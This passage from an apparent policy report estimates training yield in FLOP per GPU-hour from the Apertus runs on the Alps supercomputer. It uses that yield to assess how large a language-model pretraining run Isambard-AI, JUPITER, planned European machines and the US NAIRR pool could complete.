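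Nodes also crashed because of a race condition in the Linux kernel, a bug that appears only when two processes act in a particular order. Linux developers had published a patch in 2022, but the newest kernel validated for Alps still had the bug. The engineers worked around it by building the fix into Nvidia's driver.

The compiler failures are the clearest example of why large jobs break when small ones work. At the start of a job, an Nvidia library compiles code for the GPU, and the version in use occasionally crashed. The crashes were rare on a few nodes and nobody could reproduce them, but on thousands of GPUs at least one process was almost certain to crash, which stopped the job. The team packaged a newer version of the library into its own software image until it could upgrade everything.

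Coles and colleagues report a similar fault in the later reinforcement-learning stage, where programs on the same node sometimes picked the same network port. They put the probability of a clash at about 0.6% at small scale and about 78% on 256 nodes. If 0.6% is the chance on each node, the chance of a clash on at least one of 256 nodes is 1 − 0.994^256, or 79%, close to their figure. On 1,024 nodes, the size of the largest Apertus jobs, the same calculation gives 99.8%.

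### Checkpoints and restarts

Because one failed node stops the whole job, the team regularly saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume. If it saved too often, it would waste time saving. If it saved too rarely, each failure would destroy more work. The Young–Daly rule gives the interval that keeps the total loss smallest:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

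The Apertus team says that saving a checkpoint took a few seconds and that failures came a few hours apart. It saved every 250 steps. At full scale, a step of 16.8 million tokens took 16.8 × 10^6 ÷ (4,096 × 723) = 5.7 seconds, so 250 steps took about 24 minutes, and a failure would lose 12 minutes of work on average.

With illustrative values of 5 seconds to save and 4 hours between failures, the rule gives a checkpoint interval of √(2 × 5 × 14,400) = 380 seconds, or about 6 minutes. Saving that often would take 1.3% of the time, and redoing lost work would take another 1.3%. With the team's interval of 24 minutes, the total would be about 5%. That interval looks long for these values, but each save may have delayed training by more than 5 seconds, because the system wrote checkpoints in the background and this slowed training slightly. A full checkpoint also takes up about 1.2 terabytes,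 which is another reason to limit how many are made.

Either way, the loss is a few per cent, too little to explain why a third of the 90 days was lost. Most of the rest must have gone to restarts and the slow or stalled periods around them. The team reduced these by having each job queue its successor and save a last checkpoint when the scheduler warned that its time was nearly up. CSCS helped by extending the time limit for large jobs to 48 hours and keeping spare nodes ready to replace broken ones. An ordinary user could not have made these arrangements without the centre's cooperation.

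Some interruptions delay a project without using GPU-hours, so they don't reduce its yield. A storm knocked out Alps's lake-water cooling system, and the centre had to make room for teams competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award.

### A second campaign on the same machine

The team returned to Alps to train Apertus 1.5, which continues from the first models' parameters and adds images, audio and longer texts. It published the number of tokens, hours and GPUs for each phase, so anyone can check whether this second run, on a debugged machine, went better than the first.

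For the 70-billion-parameter model, the three main phases covered 2.0 trillion tokens on 2,048 GPUs and used 1.50 million GPU-hours. This training took 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 2.01 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.56 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. The team's own method, which counts more operations, would give about 0.61 × 10^18. Both are below the first campaign's 0.71 × 10^18, but the comparison is a little unfair because the first campaign's figure is based on an estimate for a smooth repeat, while the later figures are based on the actual run.

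The second campaign also had a heavier workload, with text sequences twice as long and a vocabulary twice as large. In tuning runs on 1,024 GPUs, the team still matched the first model's speed of about 750 tokens per second per GPU, and it kept roughly 90% of the efficiency when it doubled to 2,048 GPUs. In production, the speed ranged from 713 tokens per second per GPU in the first phase to 428 in the third.

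*Apertus 1.5* reports that the effective training rate over the whole 70-billion-parameter run was roughly 30% below the speed while running. The first campaign lost a similar share, a third. The causes were job startup, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures. The logs show 101 stretches of training in 734 hours, or one about every seven hours, with an average of about two hours lost per stretch.

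The 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 1,024 GPUs, did much better. It also ran in short stretches, 35 of them in 220 hours, but its effective rate, calculated from the same logs, was only about 2% below its speed while running. Its yield was 0.85 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. Restarts were just as frequent for the small model, so the difference must come from how much time each one wasted. A larger model has more to load, and the team found that starting a job on 512 nodes could overload individual storage servers. This is a concern for frontier-scale runs, which would use even larger models.

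Several old problems also returned in new forms. After one restart from a checkpoint, throughput on 256 nodes fell to about a tenth of normal. Experience from the first campaign helped engineers trace the drop sooner to a limit in the network software. CSCS also upgraded the operating system and the GPU driver during the project, and an early system software update had already caused failures in the team's own software setup. Because Alps keeps changing, the team had to debug it more than once.

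For about two weeks, another project needed all of Alps, so Apertus trained at night and on weekends when it could. The yield covers only the logged training. The logged pretraining runs used roughly 2 million GPU-hours, while the whole project received 9 million, excluding idle time and related projects. The rest went to work missing from those logs, including post-training, evaluation and ablations (small test runs that compare recipes). A group repeating a published recipe could skip some of that work, but should still expect to need more hours than the training run alone.

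### Evidence from other machines

JUPITER uses the same chip as Alps. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a project that trains small reference models for comparing datasets, used hundreds of GPUs at a time on JUPITER and its prototype, JEDI. It measured 320 to 395 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU, except for a tiny model that ran much slower. This is 32% to 40% of the dense 16-bit peak, close to what Apertus reached on 32 GPUs. These results show that JUPITER's chips perform as expected, but they cover only speed while running, on models far below frontier scale, and don't show how well a job on thousands of chips would run over months.

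The evidence for Isambard-AI is indirect. Each node has four GH200s and a total of 800 gigabits per second of network capacity, the same as on Alps, and both machines come from the same HPE product line. It is reasonable to assume a similar yield if Isambard-AI's staff can apply the fixes that Alps needed.

The same hardware may be able to train models considerably faster. *Sarus Suite* (2026), a test of software for running containers on supercomputers, measured about 630 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 8 to 1,024 GPUs. The machine was probably Alps, since Sarus is CSCS software and the nodes had four GPUs. If so, the benchmark ran at about 64% of the dense 16-bit peak, twice the training speed of the Apertus 1.5 model of the same size. However, the tests ran for only 25 steps, used synthetic data, had checkpointing switched off, and trained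 a more standard model. It is hard to say how much of the difference a real run could recover, but some of it probably reflects choices that a team could change.

Yields can also be far lower. The developers of Lucie 7B, an open model, pretrained it on the H100 partition of France's Jean Zay supercomputer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the run used 574,564 GPU-hours over about three months, with a corpus of about 2.3 trillion tokens. If the model saw each token once, the yield was 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 2.3 × 10^12 ÷ 574,564 = 0.17 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, a quarter of Apertus 70B's yield.

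| Pretraining run | Machine | GPU-hours | Yield (FLOP per GPU-hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Alps | 8.85 million, estimated | 0.71 × 10^18 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Alps | 1.50 million | 0.56 × 10^18 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Alps | 0.23 million | 0.85 × 10^18 |
| Lucie 7B | Jean Zay | 0.57 million | 0.17 × 10^18 |

Jean Zay's H100s are closely related to the chips in Alps, so the hardware probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The GPU-hours may include work other than the final run, and a recipe can be slow for reasons unrelated to the computing centre. Still, a team cannot count on matching the Apertus yield just because it has the same class of GPU.

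### What could raise the yield

Training in 8-bit numbers would double the theoretical peak speed, but the real gain would be smaller because only the matrix multiplications would speed up. If those ran at full 16-bit speed, they would take 31% of the running time on 4,096 GPUs, and halving that would make the job about 18% faster. They probably run slower and take more of the time, which would make the gain larger. Lower precision can also make training unstable, and a matched pair would need the same format in both runs. A group using the existing Apertus model as its control would therefore have to keep the original format and lose the speedup.

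Mixture-of-experts models can get more out of a machine because they need fewer FLOP to reach a given ability, but they may lower the yield, since sending tokens to experts on different GPUs adds traffic. On Aurora, a US Energy Department machine with Intel chips, the added traffic seems manageable. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports around 90% scaling efficiency for a 220-billion-parameter model between 384 and 12,288 GPU tiles, which are subdivisions of Aurora's GPUs. CSCS was still evaluating this kind of model on Alps when Coles and colleagues wrote their account.

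The surest way to improve the yield would be to lose less time per restart. If Apertus 70B had lost 10% of its time instead of a third, it would have yielded about 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour with the same training recipe. A well-run job on Alps can lose even less, as the small Apertus 1.5 model did, but nobody has yet shown this there for a large model.

### What could lower it

A run of 10^25 FLOP or more would probably need more than 4,096 GPUs to finish in a reasonable time. Communication between that many GPUs need not be an obstacle in itself. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes a training method for very large models that its developers tested on 12,288 GPUs. Each GPU kept 98% of its speed when the number of GPUs rose from 4,096 to 12,288 with the same work per GPU, and 92% when the number doubled from 6,144 with the total work per step fixed. Those GPUs each sustained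 more than the GH200's dense 16-bit peak, so they must be a newer type or use lower-precision numbers, and the result may not carry over to Alps. However, a frontier-scale model would give each GPU more work between exchanges than Apertus did, which helps with scaling.

Failures are a bigger worry, because twice as many GPUs should fail about twice as often. Apertus lost about half an hour for every hour of training. If doubling the GPUs doubled that loss, the run would lose slightly more than an hour per hour of training, and the yield would fall from 0.71 × 10^18 to about 0.53 × 10^18. This estimate is pessimistic because some interruptions come from scheduling and would not increase with the size of the job.

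Other users' jobs can slow a training job even when nothing fails. Raffi and colleagues ran simulated training jobs side by side on Alps, JUPITER and other machines, with up to 2,400 GPUs. They found that testing a job alone can mislead, because performance at scale also depends on where the scheduler places the job and who else is using the network. Their benchmark reproduces a real job's communication but replaces its arithmetic with timed pauses, so it is better evidence that the slowdown exists than of how large it would be in a particular run. A project without the reserved block of nodes that Apertus had might scale less well than Apertus did in its tests.

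Training on long texts is also slower. When the Apertus 1.5 team extended its larger model to texts of 262,144 tokens, each GPU processed 119 tokens per second, down from 713 in the first phase. Much of that drop comes from the extra attention computation, which the rule of thumb leaves out, but the GPUs also ran at about half their earlier FLOP/s. Researchers can avoid most of this slowdown by doing most of the pretraining on short texts.

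Staff may matter most. Engineers from Nvidia and HPE, which supplied the chips and the network, worked on the Apertus problems alongside CSCS, and the centre changed its kernel, drivers, storage and queues for the project. A small safety group with an ordinary allocation would get this help only if the computing centre chose to provide it. The group could use the published fixes and much of the software, but it would still need someone to notice when throughput drops tenfold and find out why.

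### A yield to plan with

A yield of 0.7 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour is a sensible central figure for GH200 machines, with a range from 0.5 to 1.0 × 10^18. The top of the range needs a run with few interruptions. The bottom is slightly below what Apertus 1.5 70B achieved and allows for a larger job that fails more often. The conversion is then:

GPU-hours ≈ training FLOP ÷ (0.7 × 10^18)

| Run size (FLOP) | GPU-hours at 1.0 × 10^18 | GPU-hours at 0.7 × 10^18 | GPU-hours at 0.5 × 10^18 |
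|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10 million | 14 million | 20 million |
| 10^26 | 100 million | 143 million | 200 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 500 million | 714 million | 1 billion |

The 10^25 row is a modest extrapolation, since the Apertus run was about 60% of that size. The other two rows depend on a machine sustaining the same yield through a run 16 or 80 times the size of the Apertus run.

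## What Isambard-AI, Alps and JUPITER could train

Isambard-AI, Alps and JUPITER use the same chip, so training times on all three can be estimated from their GPU counts and the Alps yield of about 0.7 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. With exclusive use, each machine could complete a 10^25 FLOP run within four months, but only JUPITER could complete a 10^26 FLOP run within a year. In practice, a project would get only part of a machine, and nobody has published a language-model pretraining run that used more than 4,096 GPUs on any of the three.

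### The three machines

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, which the UK government funded with £225 million, according to TechInformed. It has 5,448 GPUs in 1,362 nodes of four, joined by HPE's Slingshot network. The university's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* dates the government's decision to late 2023, the launch to July 2025 and the first ordinary users to August 2025. Its *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports that a year later the machine had close to 4,000 users and every call for applications had been oversubscribed. The centre is also preparing a service that runs trained AI models for users, which will presumably take some of the GPUs.

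Alps opened in September 2024 and ranked tenth on the November 2026 TOP500 list. It has 10,752 GPUs, almost twice as many as Isambard-AI, connected by the same type of network.

JUPITER is the largest and newest of the three. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU's body for buying supercomputers, procured it with German federal and state ministries, and the research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich hosts it. *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025), a set of slides from the centre, gives a project budget of €500 million. The machine opened in September 2025 and was fifth on the November 2026 list.

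JUPITER's GPU count is usually rounded up to 24,000. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas et al., 2026) gives the exact number as 23,536, in 5,884 nodes, and describes the machine as still in the last phase of its build-up. The researchers had access to about 5,200 nodes, or 88%. Jülich is also adding a CPU section, which a training run wouldn't use. The manufacturer shipped the first chips for it in September 2026, according to the Finnish outlet ETN.

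JUPITER uses Nvidia's InfiniBand network, while Isambard-AI and Alps use Slingshot, but all three give each GPU a 200-gigabit-per-second connection. Raffi and colleagues ran the same simulated training jobs on JUPITER and Alps and found broadly comparable throughput, with no consistent advantage for either. It is therefore reasonable to apply the Alps yield to JUPITER, at least for jobs of up to about 2,000 GPUs, the largest they tried.

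JUPITER has 4.3 times as many GH200 chips as Isambard-AI, but its advertised speed of "over 40 exaFLOP/s" is only about twice Isambard-AI's 21 because only Isambard-AI's figure assumes sparsity. Multiplying the GPU counts by the 8-bit speeds that Herten and colleagues list for the GH200 gives 46.6 exaFLOP/s for JUPITER without sparsity and 21.6 for Isambard-AI with it.

### Full-machine days

Full-machine days are the days a run would take if it had every GPU to itself. For JUPITER, as a calculation:

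- GPU-hours per day: 23,536 × 24 = 565,000
- training per day: 565,000 × 0.7 × 10^18 = 3.95 × 10^23 FLOP
- time for 10^25 FLOP: 10^25 ÷ (3.95 × 10^23) = 25 days

The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Machine | GPUs | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 109 days | 3.0 years | 15 years |
| Alps | 10,752 | 55 days | 1.5 years | 7.6 years |
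| JUPITER | 23,536 | 25 days | 253 days | 3.5 years |

The yield is the least certain input, and training time is inversely proportional to it. At half the yield, 0.35 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, JUPITER would need 51 days for 10^25 FLOP, 506 days for 10^26 and 6.9 years for 5 × 10^26. At double the yield, 1.4 × 10^18, it would need 13 days, 126 days and 1.7 years.

Neither double nor half the yield is likely. Apertus reached double on 32 GPUs with no interruptions, but no large job on these machines has come near that. Half would mean something had gone badly wrong, though the Lucie 7B run on the French machine Jean Zay seems to have done even worse.

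Even so, the choice between the two cases changes the answer for only a few cells. A run of 10^25 FLOP is feasible on JUPITER and Alps in both cases, and a run of 5 × 10^26 is out of reach on Isambard-AI and Alps in both, since it would outlast the machines or nearly so. Whether the middle size is feasible on JUPITER depends on the yield. At the higher yield it takes 253 days, just within the nine months that Epoch AI considers the longest sensible training run. At half that yield it would take about twice as long, well over the limit.

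### Why a real run would take longer

The table's figures are for a training run that has the whole machine to itself, which none of the centres can allow for long. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use 30% of a year's GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, 15% on Alps and 7% on JUPITER. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told TechInformed that its first open call, which ran for only a few weeks, drew enough demand to fill the machine for a year. At JUPITER, more than 120 projects had applied for time by June 2026, according to ap Verlag's *JUPITER* (2026).

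If a project instead got 4,096 GPUs, the most that Apertus used, it would complete 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP a day on any of the three machines, so 10^25 FLOP would take 145 days and 10^26 would take four years. That allocation is three quarters of Isambard-AI, 38% of Alps and 17% of JUPITER. JUPITER's main advantage here is that a project could use 4,096 GPUs for five months and still leave 19,000 for everyone else.

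Maintenance and faults also reduce the number of usable nodes. Kieckhefen and colleagues could not reach some nodes, and system administrators advised Raffi and colleagues that they had to leave out some faulty or underperforming nodes, even in blocks reserved for them.

It is also uncertain whether one training job can use a whole machine efficiently. Scientists have run single jobs at close to that size on JUPITER, including a climate model on 20,480 GPUs and a simulation of a 50-qubit quantum computer on 16,384. But a centre can clear a machine for a record attempt much more easily than for months of training, and physics simulations load the network differently from training.

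The closest thing to a full-machine AI training test is a run of the weather model by Kieckhefen and colleagues. They ran a version with 2.4 billion parameters on 20,480 of JUPITER's GPUs and measured 3.96 exaFLOP/s during the run. That is 193 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU, or 20% of the dense 16-bit peak, and each GPU kept 74% of the speed it had in a small job. The model does part of its arithmetic in 32-bit numbers, which are slower, so the percentage of peak doesn't carry over to language models. The 74% is more informative, and it's encouraging because it suggests that a job can spread over nearly all of JUPITER while each GPU keeps most of its speed.

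But that was a benchmark. The 2.4-billion-parameter version would have taken too long to train to completion, because it computes attention over stretches of 64,000 positions. The team instead trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on 1,536 GPUs. Their figures for steps and hours work out to about 279 hours of training and 7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/140 of 10^25.

A 10^25 run may be an awkward size for a full machine. Apertus trained on 4,096 GPUs with a batch of 16.8 million tokens per step, so each GPU processed about 4,100 tokens between exchanges of data. Spread over all of JUPITER, the same batch would leave each GPU about 700. A team can enlarge the batch only up to a point, because models tend to learn less from each pass over the data when batches are very large.

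Larger models fix this, because each token takes more arithmetic. As a calculation, with Apertus's batch on all 23,536 GPUs:

- a dense model with 110 billion parameters (about 10^25 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens) would give each GPU 110/70 × 4,096/23,536 = 0.27 times the work per step that Apertus did
- a model with 500 billion active parameters (about 10^26 FLOP on 33 trillion tokens) would give each GPU 500/70 × 4,096/23,536 = 1.24 times the work

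So the 25 days in the table are probably optimistic, and a team with a run of that size would do better to use a quarter of the machine for longer. Scaling is less of a problem at 10^26, but that run needs the whole machine for most of a year.

Raffi and colleagues found that, for the training methods that large language models use, efficiency dropped to around 75% on JUPITER, while the other large systems usually reached 80% to 95%. JUPITER's network consists of 25 groups of up to 240 nodes, with less capacity between groups than inside them. One simulated mixture-of-experts job did noticeably worse spread over 17 groups than inside three. The researchers hypothesize that many small exchanges running at once interfere with one another. The Alps yield already includes a 20% loss from scaling, so a drop to 75% would add only a little to the times in the table, if efficiency fell no further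 beyond 2,000 GPUs.

### How large the largest jobs have been

As far as published accounts show, no later training run on these machines has been larger than Apertus, which Coles and colleagues described as a first for academia at 70 billion parameters. A run on JUPITER has since matched its GPU count. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* reports that neuroscientists trained CytoNet, a model that analyses images of brain tissue, on 4,096 GPUs in under five days. That is at most 0.49 million GPU-hours, about a thirtieth of what a 10^25 FLOP run would need.

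On the American machine Aurora, a language model has run on 12,288 GPU tiles, but only in a scaling test. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports complete pretraining runs on 3,072 tiles. The largest model in the paper that was trained from scratch to the end of its data had 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active.

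This record does not rule out a job of 10,000 or 20,000 GPUs, but the first team to try to run one for months will have to debug the machine as well as train a model, as the Apertus team did on 4,096 GPUs.

### Could Isambard-AI train a latest-generation model in "a few weeks"?

At the opening of Isambard-AI in July 2025, McIntosh-Smith said that "a latest-generation model would take us a few weeks". At the Alps yield, all of Isambard-AI would deliver 9.2 × 10^22 FLOP a day, or 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in three weeks and 3.8 × 10^24 in six. The table compares these totals with the training compute of models for which it is known or estimated.

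| Model | Training FLOP | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2 weeks |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | 3.4 weeks |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10^24 | 7.5 weeks |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10 weeks |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.5 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2 years |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 15 years |

The claim holds for models of up to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that Meta had released that spring, falls within the limit and could fairly be called latest-generation at the time. Including it assumes that mixture-of-experts training would get the Apertus yield on Isambard-AI, which nobody has shown. The claim is wrong by a wide margin for the closed models that most people would have had in mind, such as Grok 4, which came out the same month.

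No real training run gets near the advertised speed, so a plan can't be based on it. That speed may still explain the optimism. At 21 exaFLOP/s, three weeks of training would come to 2.1 × 10^19 × 86,400 × 21 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

PCtipp's *"JUPITER" ist Europas schnellster Computer* reported a similar claim about JUPITER, that the machine could train the largest language models in less than a week at full load. In a week, JUPITER would deliver 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP at the Alps yield. That is enough to train Llama 4 Maverick, but GPT-4, which was already more than two years old when JUPITER opened, would take 53 days.

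### What researchers have pretrained on them

Most of the language models pretrained on Isambard-AI and JUPITER so far are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than 10^25 FLOP.

The documented case on JUPITER is *Open-sci-ref-0.02*, which trained models of 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens. Training the largest model on 1 trillion tokens would take 6 × 1.7 × 10^9 × 10^12, or about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of 10^25. The project spread its runs over JUPITER and three other machines. The University of Lisbon planned to use JUPITER to scale up open multilingual language models, according to ITPro's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer, Jupiter, is now live*.

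A German research consortium that includes a Fraunhofer institute trained Soofi S entirely on Deutsche Telekom's commercial cloud, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (July 2026). The model activates 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters per token and trained on about 27 trillion tokens, so the run took roughly 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP. JUPITER could have delivered that in a day and a third on the full machine, or in about eight days on 4,096 GPUs, so its size was not the reason the consortium chose a cloud.

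The best-known language project on Isambard-AI is UK-LLM, led by University College London. The team built its Welsh model by continuing to pretrain Nvidia's existing Nemotron Nano 2 on Welsh text, according to the programme of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026). The model scored 87% on Welsh benchmarks and kept its English performance. Continued pretraining takes much less compute than training from scratch and is a sensible way to add a language. It is unsuitable for many safety experiments, because the starting model has already seen the data that those experiments need to leave out.

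Other groups do train from scratch there. The UK's AI Security Institute has used the machine for pretraining experiments on small models, including one on poisoned training data. The company Iambic is building NeuralPLexer4, which predicts how proteins bind to drug-like molecules. Imperial College London leads Nightingale AI, a set of medical models that the programme describes as unprecedented in scale for academic medical teams. The programme gives no FLOP figure for either project's runs.

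Apertus, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is therefore the largest documented pretraining run on any of the three machines, with more than ten times the compute of any other run described above. JUPITER's hardware has been capable of larger runs since late 2025.

### Planned machines

The UK has the most explicit target. In January 2025 its government said it would expand the AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, by at least 20 times by 2030, and it puts the extra spending at £1 billion. If the starting point is roughly Isambard-AI, 20 times its size is the equivalent of 109,000 GH200s. Assuming the Alps yield, these could together complete 10^25 FLOP in about 5 days, 10^26 in 55 days and 5 × 10^26 in nine months. However, the expansion will probably consist of several machines at different sites, and a single training run can't easily use more than one.

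The Bristol centre is planning a successor to Isambard-AI. Such projects typically take three to five years, but McIntosh-Smith's team took Isambard-AI from concept to operation in under two, so a machine funded in 2027 could plausibly be running before 2030.

The next large European machine is LUMI-AI, in Finland, due in 2027. ETN reports that it will cost €387.8 million, use AMD's MI430X chips, and should have ten times the AI capacity of the current LUMI. Raffi and colleagues put LUMI's 16-bit peak at 4.6 exaFLOP/s. Ten times that is 46 exaFLOP/s, about twice JUPITER's 23.3. If LUMI-AI sustained 20% of its peak in training, as Alps did, it would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 127 days of full-machine time. This estimate could be wrong because "AI capacity" may refer to a shorter number format, in which case the 16-bit speed would be lower, and because the software for AMD's chips would need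 its own debugging.

In 2025, the European Commission announced plans for up to five "AI gigafactories", jointly funded by public and private partners, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Even if the chips were no faster than the GH200, one site could complete 10^26 FLOP in 60 days. These are still plans, and private partners will want much of the capacity for commercial work, so it is unclear how much time scientists would get.

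### Growth compared with frontier runs

A twentyfold expansion by 2030 is large compared with other public computing. The combined 64-bit speed of the world's 500 fastest listed machines rose only 4.4% in the six months to November 2026, and the list had fewer newcomers than at any time since 1993, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to the AI industry buying up the memory and other parts that supercomputers need. Public buyers will face the same shortage.

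Training runs have grown much faster than the UK's target of a 20-fold increase over five years. Epoch AI measured fivefold annual growth for frontier language models, which would multiply the largest runs by 20 in less than two years (5^1.86 = 20) and by about 3,000 in five. That growth probably won't last five years, because training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, and the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. But even 2.5-fold growth gives a factor of 98 over five years, five times the UK's target.

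The two biggest AI data centres, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, together have 2.1 million H100-equivalents, according to an Epoch AI figure cited by ITPro. That is about 90 times the number of GPUs in JUPITER.

For pretraining experiments, the useful measure is how many years a machine lags behind the first frontier run of the same size. Companies first trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP in early 2025. LUMI-AI could host a run of that size from 2027, at least two years later, if the run had the whole machine for four months. The expanded British pool could do it in 2030, about five years after the companies, using about half its capacity for four months.

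## What the US research resource and Energy Department machines could train

The US government owns supercomputers faster than JUPITER, but none of them are in the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the programme it set up for AI researchers. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than a year even if one project could combine every recent GPU in NAIRR. The Energy Department's Frontier and Aurora could probably complete it in a few weeks of full-machine time. Horizon, a new university machine in Texas, would need about two months.

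### A pool of separate machines

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) counts 14 other federal agencies and 28 private-sector partners. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own. University centres offer time on machines they already run for many kinds of science, and companies donate cloud computing, software or access to their models. A committee from these providers matches each accepted project to particular machines.

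The machines stand in different states, and a single training run can't easily use several of them, because copies of the model must combine their corrections after every step. On 4,096 GPUs, a step of the Apertus 70B run took 5.7 seconds. As a calculation, for the 1,360 most recent GPUs in the pool:

- time per step: 5.7 × 4,096 ÷ 1,360 = 17 seconds
- corrections to exchange: 70 × 10^9 numbers × 16 bits = 1.1 × 10^12 bits
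- time to send them once over a dedicated line of 100 gigabits per second: 11 seconds

Each training step would take at least two thirds longer, even with a dedicated network link, which no centre is likely to reserve for one project. The centres would also have to free their nodes for the same months, and a failure at any one would stop the rest.

### Where 3.77 exaFLOP/s came from

The best-known estimate of NAIRR's capacity, 3.77 exaFLOP/s, comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET added up the dense 16-bit speeds of the machines in the pilot as of April 2024 and compared the total to about 5,000 H100s. That comparison seems to use a slower version of the H100. The total equals about 3,800 GH200s at their peak of 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s each.

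Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, accounted for 87.5% of the total, with more than 27,500 GPUs of an older type. The rest of the pool added up to 0.47 exaFLOP/s, the peak speed of about 480 GH200s. Part of that came from Frontera, a Texas machine with more than 17,000 CPUs and only 360 GPUs, which is poorly suited to training a large language model.

CSET expected Summit to retire in October 2024, and Summit does not appear on the pilot's later lists. Its loss matters for large experiments because it was reserved for projects that could show they needed at least 20% of the machine, or about 0.66 exaFLOP/s. That minimum exceeds the peak speed of the largest H100-class machine in the pool today.

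The pilot had given projects about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours. Excluding 750,000 hours that had not been assigned to any machine, CSET estimated that this came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which it judged enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4.

Even that estimate is too high, because it assumes that the chips always run at full speed, which CSET acknowledges is uncommon. At the 20% of peak that Apertus obtained on Alps, the hours would have delivered about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used in the Apertus 70B run, spread over many projects and several machines.

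### The GPUs on the current list

Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, list the machines on offer in September 2025. The GPU counts were the same in January 2026, when Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, presented an updated version. Five machines have H100-class GPUs. For Vista, the largest, the calculation at the Alps yield is:

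- GPU-hours per day: 608 × 24 = 14,600
- training per day: 14,600 × 0.7 × 10^18 = 1.02 × 10^22 FLOP
- time for 10^25 FLOP: 10^25 ÷ (1.02 × 10^22) = about 980 days

The same steps give the other rows.

| Machine | Host | H100-class GPUs | Full-machine time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 | 2.7 years |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Illinois | 456 | 3.6 years |
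| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 | 12 years |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 | 20 years |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 | 20 years |

The five machines together have 1,360 GPUs, a quarter as many as Isambard-AI, and a dense 16-bit peak of 1.3 exaFLOP/s. They would supply 11.9 million GPU-hours in a year with no idle time, less than the 14 million needed for one run of 10^25 FLOP.

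The list also includes about 870 older A100s, each roughly a third as fast as an H100. Adding them raises the pool's peak to about 1.6 exaFLOP/s, still less than half of the 2024 figure. The capacity available to AI projects is smaller than either total, because NSF also allocates some of these machines through a separate programme for all fields of science.

The largest documented donation of raw computing time was one million H100 GPU-hours from the cloud company Voltage Park, according to NSF. At the Alps yield, this is 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of a 10^25 FLOP run. It would have been enough for one team to train a model with slightly more compute than the German Soofi S, but NSF intended it for a range of projects in fields such as health and climate. Michael and Middelkoop mark the contributions from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud service as "on pause", and those contributions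 still had that label in January 2026.

### An operations centre that buys no computers

NSF intended the pilot to last two years and then become permanent. In September 2025 it invited bids to run a NAIRR operations centre, offering one award of up to $35 million over at most five years. Under the terms, the centre may not spend the money on buying or operating the computers that researchers use, and it may not run the competitions that decide which machines receive funding.

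*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced on September 1 that the San Diego Supercomputer Center had won the award, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) as its partner. The two centres will build a single web portal, train and support users, coordinate the organisations that provide machines and take over functions from the pilot. This is useful work for a programme that had served about 900 research teams and educators by then. But $7 million a year would pay for very little hardware even if the terms allowed it, since Isambard-AI alone cost £225 million.

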